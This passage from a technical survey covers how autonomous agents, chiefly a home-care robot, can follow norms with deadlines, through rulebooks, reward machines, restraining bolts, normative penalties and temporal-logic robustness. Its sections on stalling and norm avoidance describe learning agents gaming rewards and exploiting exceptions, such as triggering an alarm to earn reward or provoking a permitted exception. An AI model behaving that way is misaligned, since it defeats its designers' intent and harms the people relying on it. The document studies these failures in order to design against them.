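The planner rejects the scraping plan because it does worse on collisions, however well it keeps to the lane. The car returns to its lane because 6 is less than 60. If several plans tie, the planner picks the fastest.

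The planner here requires every plan to reach the destination instead of ranking that goal among the rules, so it minimises unsafety only among plans that get there. If every route involved a collision, it would choose the mildest collision instead of staying put.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, replace weights with an order on the rules. They developed the method for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives an outcome a violation score, and a rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. The order can be partial. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists three ways two rules can be related: one has priority over the other, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable, meaning the rulebook does not rank them.

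The priority order on rules produces an order on outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it does better.

Suppose the resident dozes off at 20:05, before taking her medicine, and opening the dispenser runs a motor that makes 50 dB for a minute. The robot can open the dispenser now, which breaks N2 for a minute, or wait until she wakes at 20:30, which makes the medicine 20 minutes late. If the rulebook ranks N3 above N2, the robot should open the dispenser now, even if the motor would run for an hour. If the rulebook leaves N2 and N3 incomparable, neither option is better, and the robot needs some other way to choose. It can still rule out opening the dispenser and then not delivering the dose, because that is worse than opening it and delivering the dose.

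A weighted sum always ranks N2 against N3, even if nobody considered that ranking when choosing the weights. A rulebook lets the designer record only the priorities she is sure of. If she later ranks N3 above N2, this settles the open case without reversing any choice the rulebook already determined. Censi and colleagues study which changes to a rulebook leave such choices unchanged.

### Weights or strict priority?

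Under a weighted sum, many small violations can outweigh a serious one. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each second of noise and 1,000 for a missed emergency call. At night the robot can wait in the hall or in the bathroom. It cannot call in time from the bathroom, but waiting there spares the resident three seconds of noise each night, or 1,095 seconds a year. If there is one alarm a year, the yearly penalty is 1,000 for waiting in the bathroom and 1,095 for waiting in the hall, so the robot waits in the bathroom. Raising the penalty for a missed call to 100,000 prevents this, but the designer has to foresee how small penalties could add up.

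Strict priority prevents such trades, but it works badly under risk. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some chance of a collision, and staying in the garage carries none, so the car never leaves, however small that chance is. The home-care robot would do the same if N1 came first. In the previous section's example, it was sure to call in time only from the hall, so it would never take the resident her medicine, even if the chance of an alarm during the delivery were one in a million.

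Neufeld and colleagues weaken the strict order with a number b. They score how well a policy keeps each norm between 0 and 1, multiply each score by b raised to the power of the norm's rank, and add the results to a score for the agent's ordinary task. Norms can share a rank. A large enough b reproduces the strict order, while b = 1 gives all ranks equal weight.

Suppose that, for the car, avoiding collisions has rank 2 and reaching the destination has rank 1, ignoring the ordinary task. Suppose also that a trip always reaches the destination but has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision.

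| | Stay in the garage | Drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b = 10 | 100 | 99.9999 + 10 = 109.9999 |
| b = 2,000,000 | 4,000,000,000,000 | 3,999,996,000,000 + 2,000,000 = 3,999,998,000,000 |

With b = 10 the car drives, and with b = 2,000,000 it stays in the garage. In general, it drives whenever the chance of a collision is below 1/b, so with b = 10 it would set off even at a 9% chance of a collision, which is far too reckless. If the designer accepts a risk of one in 100,000 per trip, b should be 100,000. Choosing b therefore means choosing an acceptable level of risk, which is always zero under a strict order.

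They tried different values of b in Pac-Man, where the agent ought to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100 and, less importantly, ought not to eat the orange ghost. (The next section explains how the agent learns from penalties.) In most cases, raising b slightly improved compliance with the more important norm but led to far more violations of the other. The comparison is rough, because they searched for good penalties only with b = 10 and rescored the results for the other values.

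*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) still uses strict priority for cars, but only when an ordinary planner cannot find a trajectory that satisfies every STL rule. This can happen because other drivers break the rules, the rules are too strict, or the planner's assumptions are wrong. The lexicographic planner ranks planned trajectories by how they violate the formulas, not by the probability of a violation, so a remote chance of a collision does not by itself stop the car from driving. Such risks therefore have to be handled elsewhere, for example in how the car predicts other drivers.

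Because the car breaks a rule on purpose, the 2026 paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve the manoeuvre. At two in the morning a home-care robot may have nobody to ask, and it has only two minutes to act under N1. The carer would have to approve such choices in advance, for example by deciding that the robot may wake the resident if that is the only way to reach the phone in time.

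## How do learning agents follow norms that depend on history?

Unlike most planners in the last two sections, a reinforcement learning agent starts without information about how likely each action is to succeed. It tries actions and gradually finds a policy that earns a high total reward. A designer can teach it a norm by adjusting the rewards, but an ordinary reward cannot express a deadline.

### What an ordinary reward leaves out

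In an MDP, the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Whether a dose is late, however, depends on when the reminder came. Suppose a dose is due within ten minutes of the reminder, which comes at 20:00 on some evenings and at 20:05 on others. A dose at 20:12 is late only if the reminder came at 20:00, but it earns the same reward on every evening unless the robot's state includes the time of the reminder. The designer also cannot penalise a dose that never comes, because the state does not record that ten minutes have passed without one.

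Discounting makes later rewards worth less, which gives the robot a reason to hurry but no extra reason to meet the deadline. If a dose is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.99 per minute, then at the moment of the reminder a dose after 10 minutes is worth 9.04 and a dose after 11 minutes is worth 8.95. The minute that crosses the deadline reduces the dose's value by no more than the minute before it, so a detour worth 0.1 is enough to make the robot late.

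When the reward depends on history, the agent's state must record the relevant history too. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how much discounted reward will follow each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose a program that has the log gives +10 for a dose on time and −10 for a late one. If the agent's state leaves out the reminder time, and the two reminder times are equally common, the estimate for "hand over the medicine at 20:12" settles near 0, although the reward on any evening is either +10 or −10.

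### Rewards for whole histories

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) studied non-Markovian reward decision processes, which have the states, actions and probabilities of an MDP but a reward that depends on the whole history. Listing a reward for every possible history is impossible, so they used formulas in a past-time temporal logic to describe the histories that earn a reward. De Giacomo and colleagues do the same with LTLf. The designer pairs each formula with a reward, and at each step the agent receives the reward for every formula that is true of the trace so far.

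Such a process is equivalent to a larger ordinary MDP, the same product of world and automata that planners use. The agent receives the reward attached to a formula whenever a step takes that formula's automaton to an accepting state, so the reward depends only on the current step of the larger MDP. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proved that an optimal policy for the larger MDP gives an optimal policy for the original process.

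A program runs the automata alongside the learning agent and adds their current states to what the agent observes, so the larger MDP never has to be written out. At 20:12 the agent may see "too late" on one evening and "a few minutes left" on another, and it keeps a separate estimate for each. The automaton for the first half of N3 has twelve states, so the table of estimates grows at most twelvefold.

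### A reward machine for N3

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced a related device in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. While an ordinary automaton accepts or rejects a trace, a reward machine outputs a reward at every step. It consists of:

- a finite set of states U, one of which, u₀, is the starting state;
- a function that takes the current machine state and the propositions true at this step, and gives the next machine state;
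- a function that gives the reward for each such move.

In the general definition, a move can carry a reward function over the world's states and actions, but a single number per move is enough for N3. The machine below has one step per minute and uses invented penalties of 10 for a missed dose and 20 for a missed notice. It assumes that a new reminder comes only after the robot has dealt with the last one.

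| Machine state | What happens at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing due | Reminder without a dose | Dose due, 10 left | 0 |
| Nothing due | Anything else | Nothing due | 0 |
| Dose due, any number left | Dose | Nothing due | 0 |
| Dose due, k left, k above 1 | No dose | Dose due, k − 1 left | 0 |
| Dose due, 1 left | No dose | Notice due, 5 left | −10 |
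| Notice due, any number left | The robot tells the carer | Nothing due | 0 |
| Notice due, k left, k above 1 | No notice | Notice due, k − 1 left | 0 |
| Notice due, 1 left | No notice | Nothing due | −20 |

The machine has 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 states. On the log from the first section, it moves to "dose due, 10 left" at 20:00 and outputs −10 at 20:10. The notice at 20:14 returns it to "nothing due", so the total is −10. If the robot never told the carer, the total would be −30. The dose at 20:13 doesn't affect the total, so this machine gives the robot no reason to hand over late medicine. A designer who still wants the robot to give a late dose has to add states for it.

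The agent can also use the structure of the machine to learn faster. In the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. If the robot walks from the kitchen to the hall with 6 minutes left, the agent can also learn what would have happened with 3 minutes left, because the countdown doesn't change how the robot moves through the house. The agent therefore doesn't have to walk through every room at every value of the countdown.

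### Restraining bolts

The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, is a set of LTLf formulas with rewards. Its designer can add it to an agent that somebody else built, and the bolt and the agent may observe different things. In the game Breakout, for example, the agent observes only its paddle and the ball, while the bolt observes which bricks remain. The bolt rewards the agent for clearing the columns from left to right and gives it the state of the automaton, but not the positions of the bricks.

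De Giacomo and colleagues tested this with two agents. An agent that could move its paddle and shoot at the bricks learned the order in 5 minutes of computing on a board of 4×6 bricks, and one that could only move its paddle took an hour on 4×5 bricks. They also simulated a small robot that had to visit coloured cells on a 5×7 board in a fixed order of colours. Learning to visit two cells of each colour took 3 minutes, and learning to visit all three with a robot that had to turn before moving took an hour. To speed up learning, the bolt gave part of the reward early, as the automaton advanced. The norms in these tests involve order but not clock time, and the researchers chose each limit on learning time so that the agent always found a conforming policy.

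They also claim to prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy without observing what the bolt observes. One step of the proof assumes that, once the agent's own state is known, the bolt's hidden facts don't help to predict the next step. This assumption can fail. Suppose a party robot must not serve alcohol to minors, and only the bolt knows the guests' ages. The robot can learn which seats to avoid if the guests stay in them, but if they swap seats during the party, it can't tell from its observations where the minors are.

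### Why rewarding compliance makes an agent stall

A bolt that rewards an agent for satisfying compliance specifications also rewards it at every step when the norm is not in force, because a formula such as G(β → α) is true as long as the trigger β has not occurred. Neufeld and colleagues found that their agents prolonged their runs to collect these rewards and got stuck in cycles.

Their worked example is a merchant who starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree on the way to the market. He earns 50 for extracting a resource and 100 for each one he unloads at the market. The norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the bolt pays r at each step that doesn't break it. With the discount factor γ, three policies have these values:

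- Obey: take only the ore and reach the market. The value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- Cut: take the ore and the wood. The value is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- Stall: stay in the dangerous area and keep making hopeless attempts to escape, until a penalty of 50 after 15 attempts. The value is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Obeying is better than cutting if rγ⁴ is more than 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, so r must be above 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.1 when γ = 0.9. Stalling collects r for five more steps than obeying, so obeying is better than stalling only if r(γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁴) is less than 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵. For the same γ, this requires r to be below 60.0. No value of r meets both conditions, as these values of the three policies illustrate.

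| Reward r per compliant step | Obey | Cut | Stall | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 401 | 436 | 387 | Cut |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | 625 | Stall |
| 120 | 857 | 846 | 943 | Stall |

The lower limit of 103.1 assumes that a merchant who cuts wood loses the reward r for only one step. Under the same paper's definition of the bolt, the merchant would also lose r at every later step, because an "always" formula stays false once it has been violated. Obeying then beats cutting as soon as r is above 22.0, so any value between 22.0 and 60.0 works. But a merchant who has cut down one tree then has no reason to spare the next, so the two limits still conflict for a norm that continues to apply after a violation.

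### Penalties for violations

The remedy is to attach a negative reward to the violation specification. Neufeld and colleagues call this a normative restraining bolt. If the penalty for cutting wood in the example is p, obeying is worth 75.4, cutting is worth 143.0 − 0.656p, and stalling is worth −10.3. Obeying is the best policy for any p above 103.1. The penalty has no upper limit because the merchant earns nothing by waiting.

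Because the automaton resets after each violation, as described in the section on counting violations, the agent is not penalized for the same violation at every later step and still has a reason to avoid the next one.

An exception to a norm needs a reward that cancels the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant a penalty of 100 for taking wood and a reward of 100 if he was not yet carrying any when he took it. After training, he took wood exactly once.

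They also tested the merchant's obligation to reach the market before sunset, with a penalty of 50 for violating it. Without the norm, the merchant took the route with the most resources. After 5,000 practice runs with the norm, he took a shorter and less profitable route and arrived in time.

To choose that route, he had to act on the deadline long before it arrived. Checking each action only as it comes up would not achieve this, for the same reason it led the robot into a dead end in the planning section. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes an earlier method of this sort, in which a theorem prover removes forbidden actions from a trained agent's options and the agent learns nothing about the norms.

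Discounting weakens distant deadlines, however, as it shrank the penalty for distant harm in the previous section. If the home-care robot counted time in seconds and used a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 50 for missing N1's two-minute deadline would be discounted to less than 0.001 when the alarm went off. Yet the robot may need to set off for the hall at once. With the factor of 0.999 from the Breakout tests, the penalty would be discounted only to 44.

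### Calculating the penalties

Neufeld and colleagues found these penalties by trial and error. They later replaced this with a calculation, which Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan describe in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025). MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps separate estimates for several goals. Here, each norm is a goal, and each violation counts as −1. The designer ranks the norms strictly, and the calculation has two stages:

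1. An algorithm finds every policy that is optimal for some choice of penalties.
2. Among these, it picks the policy that respects the ranking, and a linear program finds the smallest penalties under which that policy beats all the others.

In one test, the merchant's top-priority norm was to reach the market before sunset, and his second was to avoid dangerous areas. His only way to the market led through a dangerous area. When he had only the norm against dangerous areas, he circled near his home until time ran out. With both norms, he crossed the one dangerous area he could not avoid and went around the next, although the route through it had more resources.

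The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering danger, although the sunset norm was the more important one. The penalties don't measure importance because each only has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the norm. The merchant already had a reason to go to the market, so a small penalty was enough for the sunset norm, but it also had good reasons to take the dangerous road, which called for a larger one.

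The exact method needs a lot of time and memory because the number of policies to compare can grow exponentially with the number of states. Finding the two penalties for a very small map took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

Separate estimates for each norm also let the designer switch a norm on or off without retraining. In another test, the permission to take wood came into force only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree and took wood from the second. However, the estimates describe an agent that keeps following the penalties it trained with, so after a change the resulting policy is at least as good as the old one but not necessarily the best.

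### Deadlines in Pac-Man

Tables of estimates are too small for most real tasks, so Neufeld and colleagues moved normative restraining bolts to neural networks in 2026. They used two common methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the values that Q-learning would keep in a table. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts action probabilities directly, in small steps. The network receives 83 facts about the game together with the states of the automata.

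Their version of Pac-Man has a 5×18 maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Eating a pellet earns 10 points, winning earns 500 and getting caught costs 500. After Pac-Man eats one of two power pellets, he can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The norms pull against this:

- "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts.
- "Vegetarian" is the same ban with a permission to eat the blue ghost.
- "Hungry" is an achievement obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.

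The researchers trained agents on these norms alone and in combination, including one with a duty that follows a violation (see the section on missed deadlines). The vegan norm needed the least training, 2.5 million steps with DQN. The hungry norm needed 10 million with PPO, and the two combined needed 20 million. The table gives the results for PPO, averaged over 20 trained agents that played 10,000 games each.

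| Norms | Deadline missed, per game | Ghosts eaten, per game | Games won | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.727 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry | 0.056 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | 0.036 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |

The norms in the last row conflict, because Pac-Man can meet the deadline only by eating a ghost. The designers ranked the deadline above the ban on eating ghosts. Meeting the deadline requires eating at least one ghost per game, and the agents ate 1.03, so they broke the ban only slightly more often than necessary.

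DQN did much worse on the same pair of norms. It missed the deadline in 41% of its games, ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game and won only 18% of the time, so in about half of its games it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. The deadline is a score rather than a time, so an agent that never reaches 100 points never breaks the norm. The averages don't show whether DQN held back or was caught early.

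When a permission let the agent eat the blue ghost, one act satisfied both norms, so they no longer conflicted. DQN then missed the deadline an average of 0.17 times per game, or 0.08 times with a different set of penalties.

There are too many states to calculate the penalties exactly, so Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000 for each combination of norms. They trained five agents on each set and scored the results with the weakened priority order from the previous section. An agent that needs 20 million steps takes about 5 hours to train on one processor core, so the search for one combination takes roughly 2,500 core-hours.

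DQN agents that learned from screen images broke the vegan norm only 0.001 times per game. They missed the hungry deadline 0.14 times per game on average and 0.07 times in the best trial. Training failed for the conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between cause and penalty. The agent passes up a ghost early on, but the penalty comes only when the score reaches 100. If eating the ghost also brings an immediate penalty, the agent has trouble connecting the later penalty to the ghost it didn't eat. The researchers suggest applying part of the penalty earlier, as some methods for reward machines do, but expect this to need considerable adaptation for norms.

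The Pac-Man evidence is stronger than the evidence from the merchant's map because the ghosts move at random and the researchers repeated the training many times. But the programs always had accurate information about which propositions were true. A robot that misheard an alarm during training would be penalized for violations it hadn't committed or not penalized for ones it had.

### Time windows for robots

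Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, train simulated robots to meet deadlines in clock time. They translate an MITL formula into a timed automaton, and the agent learns on the product of the automaton and the world. The agent earns a reward of 100 for progress within the permitted time windows, and any visit that is too early or too late rules out further reward.

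| Simulation | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5×5 grid, known position | Visit cell a in steps 5 to 10 and cell b in steps 15 to 20 | Learned, with and without a cost of 5 for each move |
| 10×10 grid, noisy position | Visit a in steps 10 to 15 and b in steps 25 to 30 | About 90% success |
| Office on a 4×4 grid, partial view | Visit the printer at step 5 or later, then office a at step 10 or later | Learned |

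In the first two simulations, a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time, so some missed time windows were unavoidable. The office task does not test a deadline because it has no latest time.

Wang and colleagues' formulas do not match their tasks. For the smallest grid, they write G F[5, 10] a ∧ G F[15, 20] b. Read literally, this requires a visit to a in every stretch of six steps from step 5 onwards, and the same for b from step 15. The tests reward one visit to each cell, which would be written F[5, 10] a ∧ F[15, 20] b. In the office formula, the lower bounds have no effect, because "always, at some point at least 5 steps later" means only that the robot keeps returning.

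All the time windows are measured on one clock that starts with the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation for tasks whose windows overlap or belong to independent events. N1 is affected because its two-minute window starts whenever the alarm sounds.

### Norm avoidance

Penalties remove the incentive to stall, but an agent that can influence a norm's trigger may still learn to keep the norm from applying. A pending duty can only lead to penalties, so an agent that learns from them never prefers having a duty to having none. For example, the software agent in the previous section never tests the water, so that it never has to stop distributing it.

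Rewarding the agent for fulfilling triggered duties would be worse, because it would give the agent a reason to trigger them. A home-care robot rewarded for every emergency call made within two minutes of an alarm would earn more reward by burning toast to set off the alarm.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls it norm avoidance when an agent formally keeps a norm but defeats its purpose through a loophole. In his examples, the loophole is an exception to the norm. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed outside. In a version of Pac-Man, the agent may not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost next to it, in self-defence. Because eating ghosts earns points, the agent has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts so that it may eat them.

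Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a reward that fails to measure what its designer wanted. An agent can do either without the other. Using an exception is also not always avoidance. For example, someone who had a dog before a lockdown, or wanted one anyway, can use the exception for dog walking without circumventing the lockdown. Alcaraz therefore varies three conditions when testing remedies: whether the agent itself or something outside it defeated the norm, whether a fully compliant route to the goal existed, and whether a second goal would have led the agent to the exception anyway.

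A designer can close some loopholes when writing the norm, for example by making N1 start when the alarm sounds, not when the robot hears it. An event deadline such as dinner needs the same care if the robot does the cooking, because the robot could keep the deadline from ever arriving by not making dinner.

Exceptions are harder to handle because a learning agent may trigger them deliberately. Suppose the carer lets the robot vacuum at night when there is broken glass on the floor. The robot could then finish its cleaning sooner by knocking a glass off the table. If the designer used a past operator to withdraw the permission whenever the robot broke the glass, the glass would stay on the floor all night even after an accident. A separate penalty for breaking things keeps the exception useful and removes the incentive to abuse it, provided that the penalty exceeds what the robot gains from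 vacuuming.

### Which timed norms come with a learning guarantee

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) asked which LTL objectives an agent can learn with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, for example 0.05 and 95%. The method must give a sufficient number of trial steps based only on these choices and the size of the world. After that many steps, with 95% confidence, the agent's policy must satisfy the formula with a probability within 0.05 of the best possible.

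They proved that such a guarantee is possible only for formulas whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. For example, suppose a robot can enter one of two one-way corridors, each ending in a locked door, and must eventually get through a door. One lock opens with a tiny probability p at each attempt, and the other never opens. The robot can start again as often as it likes during practice runs.

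With no time limit, the robot succeeds with probability 1 in the right corridor and 0 in the wrong one. Suppose 10,000 attempts were enough for the method. If p is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that neither lock has opened by then, and the robot can only guess. A larger number fails for a smaller p, so no number of attempts is enough in every world.

Adding a deadline makes the guarantee possible. With a limit of 120 attempts and p at one in a million, even the right corridor succeeds with a probability of only 0.00012, so a wrong guess barely lowers the robot's chance of success. When the difference between the corridors is large enough to matter, the robot detects it in practice.

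A deadline inside a norm is not enough, however. The duty created by one alarm is settled within two minutes, but N1 as a whole, G(alarm → F[0, 2 min] call), covers every alarm in an endless run. Suppose the robot can wait in either of two places, and the phone in one of them fails once in a million calls. If alarms keep coming forever, a robot that waits there will almost surely miss a call some day, and no fixed amount of practice reliably identifies the faulty phone.

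The designer can restore the guarantee by also limiting how long the norm applies. For an eight-hour night, the formula becomes G[0, 8 h](alarm → F[0, 2 min] call), which is settled within 8 hours and 2 minutes. N2 also needs a time limit, because its deadline is the resident's waking and the formula sets no latest time for that. Alternatively, the designer can assume a minimum probability for every possible event, so that a long enough run without an event rules it out.

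Discounting penalties is another way to avoid the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, whatever happens after 100 steps has almost no weight, so an agent can learn which policy has the lowest expected total penalty from a finite amount of practice. Some learning methods guarantee this for small worlds. But the guarantees apply to the discounted total, not to the probability of keeping the norm, and they do not extend to neural networks like those in the Pac-Man experiments.

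## How is lateness measured?

A deadline formula is false of a trace whether the robot acts late or not at all, but STL can also give the trace a score, called robustness. The score is positive if the robot kept the norm and negative if it broke the norm, and its size shows by how much. Space robustness measures this margin in the units of the signal, such as decibels, while time robustness measures it in minutes or steps.

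### Space robustness

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the space robustness of a statement with an upper limit, such as noise ≤ 45 dB, as the limit minus the measured value. At 30 dB, the robustness of this statement is 15. The robustness of a larger formula follows from the robustness of its parts.

| Formula | Score |
| --- | --- |
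| not φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| G[a, b] φ | the smallest score of φ between a and b |
| F[a, b] φ | the largest score of φ between a and b |

"Always" takes the smallest score because it works like a long "and", and "eventually" takes the largest because it works like a long "or". N2, evaluated over the eight hours from 22:00, therefore scores −5, the value while the vacuum runs, and it would score the same if the vacuum ran for all eight hours.

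The smallest score is hard to interpret when the parts have different units. Suppose a second norm keeps the robot at least 1 metre from the bed, and at the worst moments the noise is 43 dB and the distance is 1.3 metres. The margins are 2 and 0.3, so a planner that tries to raise the smallest score moves the robot away from the bed. If the designer measures distance in centimetres, the margins are 2 and 30, and the same planner lowers the noise.

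Space robustness does not help with N1 or N3, because a call or a dose has no quantity to measure. A designer can score "call" as 1 when it happens and −1 otherwise, but F[0, 2 min] call then scores 1 for a call after one second or after 119, and −1 for a call that is a second late or never comes.

### Time robustness

Time robustness asks how long a statement keeps its truth value. Let s(t) be 1 if the statement is true at time t and −1 if it is false. There are two measures:

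- θ⁺(t) is s(t) times the longest period, starting at t, over which the truth value stays the same.
- θ⁻(t) is s(t) times the longest period, ending at t, over which it stays the same.

Larger formulas follow the rules in the table above. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) takes these definitions from Donzé and Maler (2010). It calls θ⁺ "right" time robustness and θ⁻ "left", because θ⁺ is computed from later times, which lie to the right on the time axis. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) swaps the names, because θ⁺ measures how far events could shift left, or earlier, without changing the verdict. Calling θ⁺ "forward" and θ⁻ "backward" avoids the confusion.

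Both measures need statements that stay true over time. A call is over in a moment, so the designer replaces "call" with "called", which becomes true at 02:01:30 and stays true until the next alarm. "Delivered" works the same way for the medicine.

| Formula | Evaluated at | Forward | Backward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F[0, 10 min] delivered | 20:00 | −3 min | −60 min, if the log starts at 19:00 |
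| F[0, 2 min] called | 02:00:00 | 3 h 58 min 30 s | 30 s |
| G[0, 8 h] quiet | 22:00 | −2 min | −2 min |

The forward measure gives the lateness of the medicine. "Delivered" will stay false for another 13 minutes at 20:00 and another 3 minutes at 20:10, so the scores at those times are −13 and −3. "Eventually" takes the largest score, −3, which means the medicine is 3 minutes late. The backward measure gives the time the medicine had already been missing, which depends on when the log starts.

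For the call, the backward measure gives the spare time, which is 30 seconds. At 02:02:00 "called" has been true for that long, and no earlier moment in the window gives a higher value. The forward measure counts to the end of the log at 06:00, so it doesn't give the spare time. For N2, both measures give the length of the longest loud stretch.

If the designer had used "call" instead of "called", the backward measure would have been 0, because the call lasts only a moment. Rodionova and colleagues prove that the formula is true if the score is positive and false if it is negative, but a score of 0 can occur in either case.

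Grading the whole norm, G(reminder → F[0, 10 min] delivered), also gives a score of 0. The if-then formula means "no reminder, or the dose in time", so its score is the larger of the scores for those two parts. The reminder lasts only a moment, so "no reminder" scores 0 at 20:00, which is larger than the −3 for "the dose in time". To measure how late the medicine was, the designer has to grade the duty by itself, starting at the reminder.

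These values assume continuous time. In discrete time, the definition understates lateness by one step. With one step per minute, "delivered" is false at steps 10, 11 and 12 and true at step 13. From step 10 it stays false for two more steps, so the forward score is −2 although the medicine is three minutes late. Spare time is still correct. With one step per second, "called" is true from step 90 to step 120, which gives 30.

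Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022) show in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* that the missing step can give success and failure the same score. An act that lasts one step and is due by step 10 scores 0 whether it comes at step 10 or step 11. If the rule uses a lasting statement such as "delivered" instead, the on-time act scores much higher, but the late act still scores 0.

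### How one late task hides the others

Suppose a robot must bring a resident medicine, a glass of water and a newspaper one evening, and a jammed dispenser makes the medicine an hour late. Tasks joined by "and" get the lowest of their individual scores, so the evening's score is −60 minutes whether the water and newspaper arrive on time or 59 minutes late. A planner that maximises this score may therefore deliver both late even when it could deliver them on time.

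Buyukkocak and Aksaray compare two signals that must stay above a threshold from step 15 to step 60. The first fails for 9 steps at one end of the interval, and the second fails for 9 steps at each end. Both have the same time robustness. When they add a second task, which the first signal completes on time and the second completes 4 steps late, the two signals still have equal time robustness.

An "or" in a norm can also hide lateness. A notice to the carer can satisfy the complete N3 in place of a dose. The notice came one minute before its deadline, so the backward score of N3 is one minute, which doesn't show that the medicine was late.

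Buyukkocak and Aksaray reject averaging the time robustness over all moments, instead of taking the smallest value, because a long enough mission makes the average arbitrarily low. For example, if a vacuum jams at 05:50 and never stops, the forward score at that moment is −10 minutes if the log ends at 06:00 and −6 hours 10 minutes if it ends at noon.

### Letting deadlines slip

The alternative is to measure how far the deadline would have to move for the robot to meet it. *Time Window Temporal Logic* (Vasile, Aksaray and Belta, 2016) does this with a logic that writes each task together with its window. "Stay at A for 4 steps, somewhere between steps 0 and 10" is written [H⁴ A]^[0, 10]. In STL, the same task is F[0, 6] G[0, 4] A, where the deadline of 10 doesn't appear.

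A relaxed formula replaces each deadline b with b + τ. The smallest τ that makes the formula true is 3 minutes for the medicine and −30 seconds for the call, so one signed number measures both lateness and spare time. Vasile and colleagues build a single automaton that represents the formula for every possible τ. Unlike with a counting automaton, the work of building it does not depend on the length of the windows. *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) continues research on planning with this logic.

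With several deadlines, Vasile and colleagues score the formula by its largest τ, so the score doesn't reflect how late the other tasks are. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (2021) uses the sum of the τ values instead. The sum falls with every minute saved on any task, but as written, a task finished ten minutes early cancels out another finished ten minutes late. A designer who doesn't want that can count early finishes as zero.

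Buyukkocak and Aksaray apply the idea to STL. For an "eventually" task, their score is the slip divided by the largest slip that the designer allows, which is a tolerance times the number of steps in the window. A task that slips further than this scores 1, and the planner may drop it. For an "always" task, the score depends on how many steps the planner must trim from the two ends of the interval. The score for "and" is the average of the task scores, so every task affects it.

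With one step per minute and a tolerance of 1, N3's window has 11 steps and the late medicine scores 3/11, or about 0.27. The punctual call scores 0, regardless of how much time it had to spare.

The score for "always" suits N2 badly. The vacuum ran for two minutes an hour into the night, so the planner has to trim the first 62 minutes to remove those two, and the score is 62/481. Two minutes of vacuuming at midnight would give a score of 122/481. Trimming makes more sense when a robot must stay in a region and arrives late or leaves early.

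In their main simulation, a robot has to visit region A between steps 32 and 42, stay in region C from 47 to 67, and visit region B between 77 and 87. It cannot do all three, so the researchers compared what different planners gave up.

| The planner optimises | Visit to A | Stay in C | Visit to B | Solving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal relaxation | 4 steps early | 53 to 67 | 2 steps late | 39 s |
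| Forward time robustness | On time | 59 to 65 | 8 steps late | 1,119 s |
| Backward time robustness | 11 steps early | 50 to 62 | On time | 633 s |

Buyukkocak and Aksaray report the results in their own measure, which favours the planner that optimises it. But a plain count of the steps missed, early or late, also favours the first planner, with 12 against 22 for the second and 19 for the third.

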